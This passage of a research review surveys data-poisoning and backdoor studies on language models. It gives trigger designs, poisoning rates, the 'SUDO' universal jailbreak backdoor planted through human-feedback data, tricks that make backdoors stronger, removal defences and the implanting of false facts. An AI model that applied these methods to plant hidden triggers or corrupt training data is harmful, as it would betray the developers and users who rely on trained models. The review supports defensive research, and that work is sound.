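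The German runs on GPT-3.5 don't have this limit. Their clean examples were the same sort of question as the poisoned ones, with English answers, and using a hundred times more of them changed little. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also varied the two counts separately, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that uses software tools. Again the number of poisoned examples decided whether the model learned the behaviour, and no run with fewer than 750 of them succeeded. The largest clean set was only four times the size of the smallest, though, so the study could have missed a weak effect.

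The clean examples had little influence on whether the model learned the planted behaviour, but they limited it to inputs with the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model usually showed the behaviour on inputs without the trigger too.

### Slow erosion

In all these runs, the model kept seeing poisoned examples while it trained on clean data. Souly and colleagues also trained poisoned copies of Pythia on clean text alone for at least 1,700 further steps, and the attack success rate slowly declined. How fast it declined depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every copy began the clean training with a success rate near 100%.

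In one of these runs, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount. Right after the poisoning, the model also switched to German after some strings that merely resembled the trigger, but clean training soon corrected nearly all of these mistakes. Ordinary text is full of odd strings followed by more English, so it probably provides direct evidence against "switch to German after anything odd" but almost none against "switch to German after this string". The second rule faded far more slowly.

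In the Llama experiment, training on 100,000 harmless examples after the poisoning brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Likelihoods can't explain this drop, because the planted and ordinary rules predict those examples equally well. The likely cause is wear, meaning that updates that improve other things accidentally damage the backdoor, and nothing in the clean data repairs it.

Clean data can weaken a backdoor much faster when it trains the model against the payload. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on German questions with English answers. About a hundred of these examples, all without the trigger, were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%. The examples discourage answering in German, and the backdoor presumably uses the same internal mechanisms as any other German answer.

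Clean training does not always erode a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors from pretraining survived a full course of clean post-training in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their main runs, poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, a far larger share than in the 13-billion-parameter models above. Still, the backdoors survived more strongly in the larger of their models, which is discouraging for developers who rely on clean training to remove them.

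### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

In the results so far, adding clean data has either weakened a backdoor or made no difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that it can also strengthen one. Poisoned examples that did almost nothing alone produced a working backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model that generated its training data, even if the data seem unrelated to the trait, provided that both began as the same model. The teacher here was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, instructed to answer only in German. It generated lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael, and the researchers discarded any reply that wasn't purely a list of numbers. The poisoned examples therefore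 contained no German, and any trace of the instruction had to be in the choice of numbers.

A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, whoever was asking. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. With these added, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. With Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model from Google, and three times as many poisoned lists, adding clean lists raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

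The effect also appeared when the total stayed at 30,000 examples and only the mixture changed. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned lists, 58.7% when they made up 30% of the data, and 0% again when they made up all of it. A second set of runs showed the same rise and fall but averaged only 36.7% at the 30% mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

Three further experiments did without subliminal learning:

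- In one, the poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird species with names from an 1838 book that have since gone out of use. Training on such names can make a model talk as if it lived in the 19th century. The clean examples gave names from the same book that are still current, to users called James and Alice.
- In another, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion that would grade its work, under a system prompt (the standing instructions above a conversation) that asked it only to pass the grading. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks under a standard prompt. The trait was misalignment, meaning harmful answers to unrelated questions.
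- The last used a small image classifier and handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The clean examples were the same kinds of digit without that patch and with correct labels. The test was whether the patch would also turn a 5, 6, 8 or 9 into a 7.

The table gives the share of triggered test inputs on which the model showed the trait. In the first two rows, the runs with less related data used a different number of examples than the other runs, so only the broad contrast is meaningful.

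| Experiment | Poisoned examples alone | With clean data of the same kind | With less related clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers (Qwen) | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona (Qwen) | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 0.5% |
| Misaligned answers (Qwen) | 6.7% | 15.7% | 6.0% to 9.7% |
| Patched digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | 6.2% |

The misalignment result is the weakest of the four. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same prompt, so the rise is real but modest. The persona figures are probably too high, because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that it had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Neither problem affects the German answers or the digits, which are simple to score.

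More clean data usually means more training steps, so Clarke and colleagues tested whether the extra steps explained the effect. They trained a student on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture needed, and it still never answered in German. The misalignment and digit experiments used the same number of steps throughout. They also ruled out the amount of poisoned data as the explanation, since training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones never brought the rate above 4.0%.

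The kind of clean data mattered a great deal. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers left the German rate at 0%. For the birds, the best clean data were the modern names of the same species that appeared in the poisoned examples. When the researchers removed the names from every prompt in nine versions of the number experiment, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

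### Three rules instead of two

These results no longer look paradoxical once we consider a third rule besides the ordinary and planted ones, "show the trait on every task of this kind, whoever is asking". It predicts the poisoned examples exactly as well as the planted rule, "show the trait when Michael is asking", because every poisoned example has both the task and the name. Poisoned data therefore can't distinguish between these two rules, just as clean data can't distinguish between the planted rule and the ordinary one.

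When the poisoned lists don't show whether the trait depends on the name or the task, the result depends on the student's prior, which seems to favour the task. The request for numbers and the format of the reply fill the whole example, while the name is a single word. A student that ties German to number lists has no reason to speak German when Michael asks for a short story, so the test finds no backdoor. Clean lists contradict the link between German and number lists, since they have the task without the trait. The name is then the best remaining explanation for whatever is peculiar about the poisoned lists. Because the name can appear in any conversation, a student that ties German to it can speak German outside number lists too.

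In the digit experiment, the classifier trained without clean examples read 83.5% of the *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had learned the rival rule that these digits count as sevens, largely regardless of the patch. Adding clean digits stopped this, and the classifier then treated the patch as a sign of a 7 even on digits that were never poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues also measured how far training had shifted the internal activity of two of the German students in the direction in which an instruction to speak German shifts the original model. The instruction itself produces a shift of 736. A student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists had shifted by 100 on prompts from Michael and by 51 on prompts from others, too little in either case to change its answers. A student trained on 5,000 of the same lists and 100,000 clean ones had shifted by 600 on prompts from Michael. On prompts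 from others, its shift was almost at right angles to the German direction. Training on the poisoned lists alone produced a slight leaning towards German for everyone, and the contrast with clean lists made that leaning strong and specific to Michael.

The researchers point out a parallel in the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. If a light and a tone always come together before food, an animal that associates the food mostly with the light will learn little about the tone. Showing it the light without food weakens that association, and the animal can then learn to associate the food mostly with the tone.

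The third rule may also explain why clean data strengthened these backdoors but not the ones in the earlier fine-tuning and pretraining runs. The poisoned texts for Pythia are in English up to the trigger, so each one contains evidence against "always write German". In the GPT-3.5 runs, even the smallest training set had around 900 English answers and fewer than 100 German ones. The Llama runs paired every poisoned example with a refusal. All three setups included a contrast between behavior with and without the trigger from the start, so adding more clean data may have had little further effect.

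### Dividing the credit

Clarke and colleagues put the idea into a small regression model. Suppose each poisoned example shows one unit of the trait. The model credits a part $t$ to the task and a part $g$ to the trigger, and leaves a remainder $r=1-t-g$ unexplained. On average, it chooses the split that minimises

$$n_p\,r^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,t^2+c\,g^2 .$$

The first term is the error on the $n_p$ poisoned examples. The second is the penalty for attributing the trait to the task. It grows with the number of clean examples $n_c$, because they contain the task without the trait, and with $q$, which measures how closely those examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt. The constants $a$ and $c$ penalize moving away from the original model. They act like $a$ extra examples of the task without the trait and $c$ extra examples of the trigger without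 the trait. In a regression, such penalties are equivalent to a prior. The constant $a$ is assumed to be much smaller than $c$, because a prominent feature such as the task needs only a small change in its weight to have a given effect.

At the minimum, moving a little credit from one part to another brings no gain, so

$$n_p\,r=(a+q\,n_c)\,t=c\,g .$$

Expressing $r$ and $t$ in terms of $g$ and using the fact that the three parts add up to 1 gives the share that goes to the trigger, which the paper calls $L$:

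$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)} .$$

With 5,000 poisoned examples, $q=1$, and the researchers' illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the denominator is $1+0.3+30$ when there is no clean data, so $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 10,000 clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.15 and raises $L$ to 0.69.

| Clean examples | Credit to the task | Credit to the trigger, $L$ | Unexplained |
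|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the model fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly, but the fit depends almost entirely on the task rather than the trigger. Adding more poisoned examples doesn't help, because even an unlimited number leaves $L$ at 0.03. Adding clean data makes the fit slightly worse and shifts that dependence to the trigger. No amount of clean data can raise $L$ above $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which is 0.77 here, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. Unrelated data ($q=0$) have no effect.

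In this model, the constant $c$ comes closest to measuring the prior's resistance to the trigger rule. With plenty of matching clean data, the trigger gets half the credit when the number of poisoned examples equals $c$, so an experimenter could estimate $c$ by finding that number. Without such data, $L$ hardly depends on the number of poisoned examples, so counting them would tell the experimenter almost nothing about $c$.

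### What the formula leaves out

The formula reproduces the shapes of the curves, but several results contradict it. It predicts that poisoned examples alone should never be enough, but Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, and always did so with 200,000. The formula also implies that more examples of both kinds should always strengthen the backdoor. But in a further experiment with a misaligned teacher, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists produced misaligned answers to Michael 70% of the time, while 150,000 of each produced them only 26% of the time.

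It also does not account for batches. Once there were so many clean examples that the average batch held less than one poisoned example, adding more clean examples could weaken the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned lists, the best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. Like the results of Souly and colleagues on learning rates, this suggests that what a network learns depends on the sequence of updates as well as on the evidence.

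The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, made the largest difference. The experiments above mostly used AdamW, which adapts the step size separately for each parameter. Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma on a mixture that produced German answers 88% to 98% of the time under AdamW. With plain SGD, Gemma never answered in German at any of three learning rates. In the bird experiment with Qwen, SGD passed on a little of the 19th-century persona but did not tie it to the name, with rates of 8.8% for Michael and 10.1% on the control prompts. The optimisers may differ because adaptive steps amplify weak signals, and a single name is a weak signal compared with a whole task. The researchers also could not rule out that the SGD runs trained too little.

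If the difference between optimisers is real, it complicates the Bayesian picture, because the "prior" that a backdoor has to overcome would be a property of the whole training procedure, and a measurement with one optimiser might not hold for another. The optimiser made little difference in the small classifiers that Mingard and colleagues trained, but here it seems to determine whether training attributes the behaviour to the trigger at all. The evidence so far comes from fine-tuning two small language models, nearly always by training a small set of added weights, so nobody knows whether pretraining follows the same pattern.

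Clean data without the trigger rarely distinguish the planted rule from the ordinary one, but they can eliminate a rival rule that the network might otherwise learn from the poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor therefore depends on which rivals the rest of the data eliminate. With the same Qwen model, trigger and payload, 1,500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones brought the rate of German answers to 70%, while 100,000 poisoned lists alone never brought it above 4%.

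## What happens when clean examples contain the trigger?

If some clean documents contain the trigger and continue normally, a backdoor's success should depend on the ratio of poisoned documents to these clean ones. Lisa Bouger, Théo Lasnier and colleagues came close to testing this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted backdoors in language models and then trained the models on ordinary text with the triggers inserted.

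### Planting and removing eight backdoors

The researchers used eight harmless backdoors, in four pairs. The first pair switches the text to French or German, the second makes its tone positive or negative, the third makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and the fourth makes it continue in capitals or lower case. Each trigger is a sequence of three rare words, such as "Chai Noor Strudel". The researchers used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. The Gaperon models already had the French and German backdoors from pretraining, so they added only the other six to those models.

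To plant the backdoors, the researchers trained the models for 50 steps on web documents, with poisoned examples of each backdoor making up 1% of every batch. The trigger came after 25 to 50 words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 more steps on new web documents. In 1% of these, the opposing examples, they inserted the trigger at a similar point but kept the original continuation. A control model got the same further training on text without triggers.

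The control training left the backdoors working, but the 20 steps with opposing examples suppressed the targeted one. Those steps did little other damage, since scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within about two points of the control model's.

A batch held 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. If each sequence contains one document, planting took about 512 poisoned documents per backdoor and removal took about 205 opposing ones. Training the control model on about 20,500 documents had no effect on the backdoors, so removal depended on the 205 or so documents that contained the trigger. Many web documents are shorter than 4,096 tokens, and each sequence may have held several. The document counts would then be higher, but the ratio of poisoned to opposing documents would still be five to two.

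### More removal than the evidence predicts

With 512 poisoned and 205 opposing documents, the rule that best fits the data gives the payload 71% of the time. Bouger and colleagues tested their models by always taking the most probable next token, so a model following this rule would have shown the payload on nearly every triggered input. Their models showed it less often, so the opposing documents had more influence than we would expect from their number alone.

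A Bayesian reasoner might still drop the backdoor if its prior gap were so large that the 512 poisoned documents had only just overcome it. Such a large gap is hard to believe of the Gaperon models. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the report on their training, each language backdoor came from 25,600 poisoned documents, each appearing once among trillions of pretraining tokens. Bouger and colleagues planted the same two behaviours in Llama and Qwen models with about 500 documents each, so 25,600 was probably far more than necessary. After 205 opposing documents, the best-fitting rule would still produce the payload 99% of the time. Yet in the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. On these estimates, each opposing document outweighed about 125 poisoned ones.

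The likely reason is that the removal phase came last, and every triggered document in it trained the model against the backdoor. If we apply the ratio formula to that phase alone, the payload's share is zero, which fits the result much better than the 71% or 99% from the full history.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that backdoors survive clean training because the clean data don't contain the trigger. It is much weaker evidence of how many opposing examples would have prevented the backdoors, because with both kinds of example present throughout training, the model would have had to keep fitting the poisoned documents while it learned from the opposing ones.

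### Removing backdoors that nobody targeted

Removing one backdoor could also weaken others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the trigger for German, capitals or lower case also suppressed the French backdoor. Most of these effects ran in both directions. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor, which was planted after pretraining and was only 50 steps old, weakened the French and German backdoors planted during pretraining.

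The two fixed phrases were the exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor left them almost fully working, although removing one of the phrases weakened some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as writing in French.

To find out when removing one backdoor also removes another, researchers measured how much each of the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks changed during removal training. For example, they took texts ending in the French trigger and compared the changes caused by training against the German trigger with those caused by removing the French backdoor directly. The more similar the two sets of changes, the lower the French backdoor's success rate. The rank correlation was around 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The success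 rate typically stayed high until the changes became quite similar, then dropped sharply. Part of the correlation is unsurprising, because the comparison model has already lost the French backdoor and both measures change during training.

The effect on the other backdoors depended heavily on the share of removal documents that contained the trigger. It grew quickly as the researchers raised that share, then levelled off. A higher share over the same number of steps also means more opposing documents, so this test can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number of documents. A higher learning rate also made removal spread further.

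By the strict definition, documents with the German trigger are silent about the French backdoor. A Bayesian reasoner comparing only the ordinary rule and the French backdoor would keep the backdoor, because 512 documents favour it and none count against it. The network lost the backdoor anyway, so training can remove a planted behaviour without any example that contradicts it, provided that the examples contradict something similar.

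This could happen because the backdoors share parts of the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the attention heads activated by Gaperon's language triggers largely overlap with those that normally encode the output language. If the French and German backdoors both depend on a link from odd strings to these heads, weakening the link for one trigger could weaken it for the other. That would not explain why the letter-case backdoors are connected to the language ones, so the network may also have learned something more general, such as "ignore three rare words in a row".

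Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that possibility, since all their triggers have the same form. In one test, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on it. They tested only this pair, and the two backdoors might not have affected each other much anyway.

The odd strings in ordinary web text could counteract a backdoor in the same indirect way, but the control run suggests that this effect is weak, at least over 20 steps.

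### Defences that add their own triggers

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could try to exploit this spread by planting other backdoors and then removing them. Kim and Lee (2026) tested this defence in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. They poisoned 20% of 52,000 instruction-answer pairs so that the attacker's trigger led to rude answers or refusals. They also added four triggers of their own, each in 1% of the examples and each followed by a fixed string of random words. In a second stage, they inserted their own triggers into the instructions of 128 clean examples and trained the model to prefer the normal answer to the random words.

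The table gives the attack success rate for rude answers in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For comparison, Kim and Lee trained the poisoned model on 128 clean examples without triggers.

| Attacker's trigger | Poisoned model | After clean examples only | After the full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| An inserted sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| A sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0% |
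| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0% |

The defence worked against triggers that looked nothing like the defender's, including a sentence structure and a writing style. This is better evidence than the owl test that the effect spreads across different kinds of trigger, although the defence differs from clean training because it includes the extra triggers in the first stage and explicitly penalises the random words in the second.

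The last row is also a small test of opposition. Clean examples alone almost eliminated the writing-style backdoor, probably because some ordinary instructions resemble GPT-4o's style and therefore partly contain the trigger. The poisoned model's performance on clean instructions supports this explanation. It answered only 42.2% of them properly, against 57.8% for a model that had never been poisoned, so it was probably giving rude answers to some ordinary instructions too. Training on the clean examples raised the figure to 55.5%. The word and sentence backdoors barely changed, and their triggers almost never occur in clean instructions.

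Kim and Lee also measured how the triggers change the model's internal activity after the first stage. For the backdoor in which a rare word triggers rude answers, about 43% of the change caused by the defender's triggers lay along the two main directions of the change caused by the attacker's trigger. The share for a harmless nonsense word was similar, at 47%. The model may therefore treat odd words alike even without the defender's training, which would help explain why removal spreads between them.

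How well the defence worked depended on the number of defensive triggers. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, two or four triggers brought the success rate of every attack below 2%, but with six the rates were between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model that anything odd calls for a special response.

Kim and Lee included their triggers from the start, but in the first stage they paired them with a payload. They didn't add examples in which the model should ignore the triggers until the second stage, so recency may have helped here too.

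Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P*, did everything in a single stage. They added a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the training examples and taught the model to answer those with a new set of labels. When the model is used, they add the same trigger to every input. This cut the success rates of two attacks on Qwen3-8B from 100% to 0.3% and 13.8%. The training teaches the model to follow a second cue that overrides the attacker's. It doesn't include examples in which the attacker's trigger appears with the correct answer, so it doesn't test opposition either.

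### A backdoor that needed 5% of the data

If clean data are silent, a small number of poisoned examples should be enough to plant a backdoor, whatever share of the data they make up. The well-known attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) seems to contradict this, because the attacker had to poison about 5% of the data to plant a backdoor through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

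In this kind of training, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. A chat model is then trained on a set of prompts to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 comparisons that favoured harmless answers. In some of them, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. They wanted the word to unlock harmful answers to any prompt.

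The clean comparisons did not contain the trigger, so they were silent about it in the strict sense. The reward model was easy to poison. Without poisoning, it ranked the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, cut its accuracy on triggered pairs to 42.5% but did not lower its accuracy on clean pairs. The chat model was much harder to poison. In both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the data, or about 2,130 comparisons, was poisoned.

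Rando and Tramèr suggest that the method is robust because human annotators often disagree, so it has to cope with noisy labels. Noise does reduce the evidence in each comparison. Suppose the ordinary rule predicts human choices correctly 73% of the time and the planted rule predicts the swapped labels equally well. A poisoned comparison then adds about one nat of evidence for the planted rule when its original label fitted the ordinary rule and subtracts about one when it did not, averaging 0.46 nats. That is about a twentieth of the 9 nats assumed earlier for a sudden change to German.

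On this rough estimate, the 212 comparisons provided just under 100 nats. Since they were enough to push the reward model's accuracy below 50%, its prior gap was probably no larger than that. This limit is much tighter than the one from the gibberish documents, although training may have used each comparison more than once, and the poisoned conversations also appeared in an earlier training stage. Noisy labels should hinder the reward model most, but the reward model was the easy part, so the difficulty must come mainly from somewhere else.

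### Why the chat model was harder to poison

The chat model's training objective adds up the rewards and subtracts a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Leaving out a further term that preserves general language skills, the ideal trained model $\pi$ chooses between a harmful answer $h$ and a safe answer $s$ to a triggered prompt with log odds

$$\log\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(s)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(h)}{\pi_0(s)}+\frac{r(h)-r(s)}{\beta},$$

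where $r$ is the reward. The starting model acts as a prior and the difference in reward acts as evidence. The share of prompts that contain the trigger doesn't appear, so with unlimited training a rare trigger would work as well as a common one.

The poisoned share can matter even when the data contain no conflict. More poisoned comparisons make the reward model favor harmful answers more strongly, which increases $r(h)-r(s)$. A larger share also gives the chat model more triggered prompts to train on. One pass at 0.5% includes only 212 of them, and the attacker can't supply harmful answers at this stage. The chat model has to generate a harmful answer before the reward model can reinforce it, and a model trained to be harmless will seldom do so.

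Rando and Tramèr tried to separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of triggered prompts seen in training. Two passes over data with 3% poisoning contain about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than the 2,130 in one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. They concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. However, the reward model was also less thoroughly poisoned in the 3% runs, which could explain the difference. It preferred the harmful answer in 62% of triggered pairs, compared with 72% at 5%. All the experiments also used one dataset size, so the apparent need for 5% poisoning could instead be a need for about 2,000 poisoned comparisons.

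A lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) used the same comparisons with direct preference optimisation, which trains the chat model on the pairs without a reward model or a practice stage. Random poisoning again needed 4% to 5% of the data.

The choice of comparisons made a large difference, though. When the researchers swapped the labels on the 212 pairs that a cleanly trained model was most confident about, Llama 2's answers were about as harmful as with 1,700 random pairs. The log-odds calculation would predict this, because a swapped label is stronger evidence when the ordinary rule gives it a lower probability. But Rando and Tramèr found no consistent benefit from a similar selection when they poisoned reward models, so the amount of evidence per comparison is probably only part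 of the explanation.

When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only prompts about murder, a rate of 3% was enough, but the backdoor did not extend far beyond that topic. The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on how widely the payload has to apply and partly on how strongly the prior resists it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned conversations, without reinforcement learning, did not produce a universal backdoor even at 10%.

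Pathmanathan and colleagues also swapped labels without adding a trigger. The clean comparisons then directly opposed the poisoned ones, and both were present from the start of training. In a Mistral model, carefully selected poisoning without a trigger needed about 25% of the data. Even random poisoning with a trigger worked much better.

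## How do planted behaviours fare when there is no trigger?

Without a trigger, a planted behaviour competes with the ordinary one on the same inputs. If the clean data cover those inputs, success should depend on the fraction of relevant examples that are poisoned, not on the number of poisoned examples. But a false claim about something people rarely discuss may be almost as easy to plant as a response to a nonsense string, because few clean examples contradict it.

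### Preferences that the web rarely contradicts

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested attacks with and without triggers. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models ordinary chat training. The untriggered attack used conversations in which an assistant always favoured the same side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other fifty were factual, and the assistant gave the false answer, such as that California is larger than Texas.

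On new wordings of the questions, the poisoned models leaned towards the planted answers for both products and facts. The triggered gibberish attack produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Its apparently large advantage may partly reflect how the attacks were tested. Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates only for the gibberish attack, and the budgets covered different numbers of behaviours. If the hundred comparisons shared their 100 million poisoned tokens equally, each had about a million, which is also what the gibberish attack had at 0.001%. Another triggered attack, a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers, had no measurable effect on safety after the chat training, even at 0.1%.

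All these models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from that of their share. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, varied both. They planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, by repeating 40 short questions and answers that an attacker could post as web comments. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest. On 20 new questions, they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so between 52% and 55% of the time, so ordinary text had given them almost no preference.

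The number of poisoned tokens is the poisoned share multiplied by the size of the training set. The table pairs runs that had similar numbers of poisoned tokens but a tenfold difference in share. It shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller training set, larger share | Larger training set, smaller share |
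|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 9.5 (65M parameters, 0.01%) | 11.1 (709M, 0.001%) |
| about 560,000 | 16.0 (150M, 0.01%) | 11.2 (1.3B, 0.001%) |
| about 2.7 million | 18.6 (65M, 0.1%) | 17.6 (709M, 0.01%) |
| about 5.6 million | 20.1 (150M, 0.1%) | 18.7 (1.3B, 0.01%) |

The second pair is a poor match, but overall the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect much better than their share does. At a constant share of 0.001%, the rise went from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Model size changed along with the amount of data, so the effect might be greater because larger models learn more from each token. Still, this looks like the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, and the likely reason is the same, that hardly any clean text is about whether Citroën is better than Renault.

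The preference spread only partly to new questions. At the highest rate, the score stayed between 71% and 74% at every model size, even though the largest model must have read the same 40 texts thousands of times. Some of what it learned was probably the wording of the texts. Later instruction tuning on unpoisoned data removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

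More of the training data should contradict medical misinformation, since the web contains plenty of correct medical text. Alber and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that was 0.001% false medical claims. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks didn't change. So a tiny share of false claims can do some damage despite contrary text, but this result doesn't show how much contrary text there was on each point, or whether a larger training set would have diluted the effect.

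### Facts that clash with earlier knowledge

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, come closer to measuring how opposition affects a planted claim. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false fact for granted, and a second model trains on them. They implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, usually with 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. The facts fell into four groups:

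- events after the model's training data ended, which nothing in those data contradicted
- false versions of earlier events, which contradicted some of the data but no basic knowledge
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

The model firmly adopted most facts in the first three groups. It used them in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F, and it defended them in debates. It adopted the egregious facts less firmly. The model that had learned the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

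Answers generally began to follow the false fact at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. The more plausible facts were well established by 10,000 documents, while the egregious ones became better established with more. The egregious facts also needed more varied documents. For one of them, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

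Slocum and colleagues then checked whether a fact's prior plausibility predicted how well it took hold. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained around 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. The result is encouraging for the inference from backdoors, because it shows that ease of planting tracks an independent measure of plausibility when the method and the amount of data are held fixed.

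What it tracks, though, is mostly a record of earlier data. Bayes' rule can run in stages, with the posterior from one stage serving as the prior for the next. If pretraining supplied $n_t$ opposing examples worth $e_t$ nats each, a false fact enters fine-tuning with a gap of

$$G' = G+n_t e_t,$$

where $G$ is the gap before any training. The synthetic documents have to overcome $G'$, even though the fine-tuning data contain nothing against the fact. Gravity's inverse cube law is hard to implant because thousands of physics texts contradict it, and this tells us little about whether an untrained network would find an inverse square any more natural than an inverse cube. A backdoor's planted rule has almost no such history behind it, so its $G'$ is close to $G$.

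False facts planted with a cue can take fewer documents to instil but be held less firmly. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents that each came after a prompt stating a false fact, using about 200 to 500 documents per fact. The model held to the stated facts more firmly than one that had only been told them, but it gave way under pushback more easily than models trained without a cue on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The cue may not be the cause of that weakness, because the two methods used such different numbers of documents.

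### False capitals that rarely change a decision

A model can repeat a claim without using it elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on a thousand statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. Pretraining must have contained many correct statements about these capitals, but the fine-tuning data contained none.

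The researchers also had the models play a guessing game with eight cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is among four of the cities, and a fixed rule then picks the city that best matches the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. The false association had spread to new phrasings of the question, but much less to a task that merely relied on it.

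The training texts probably explain much of the difference between this result and that of Slocum and colleagues. They found that using varied documents had little effect on a model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of a fact in other tasks. Although a thousand near-identical statements are strong evidence about how such statements end, they are only weak evidence that Berlin's government buildings are in France.

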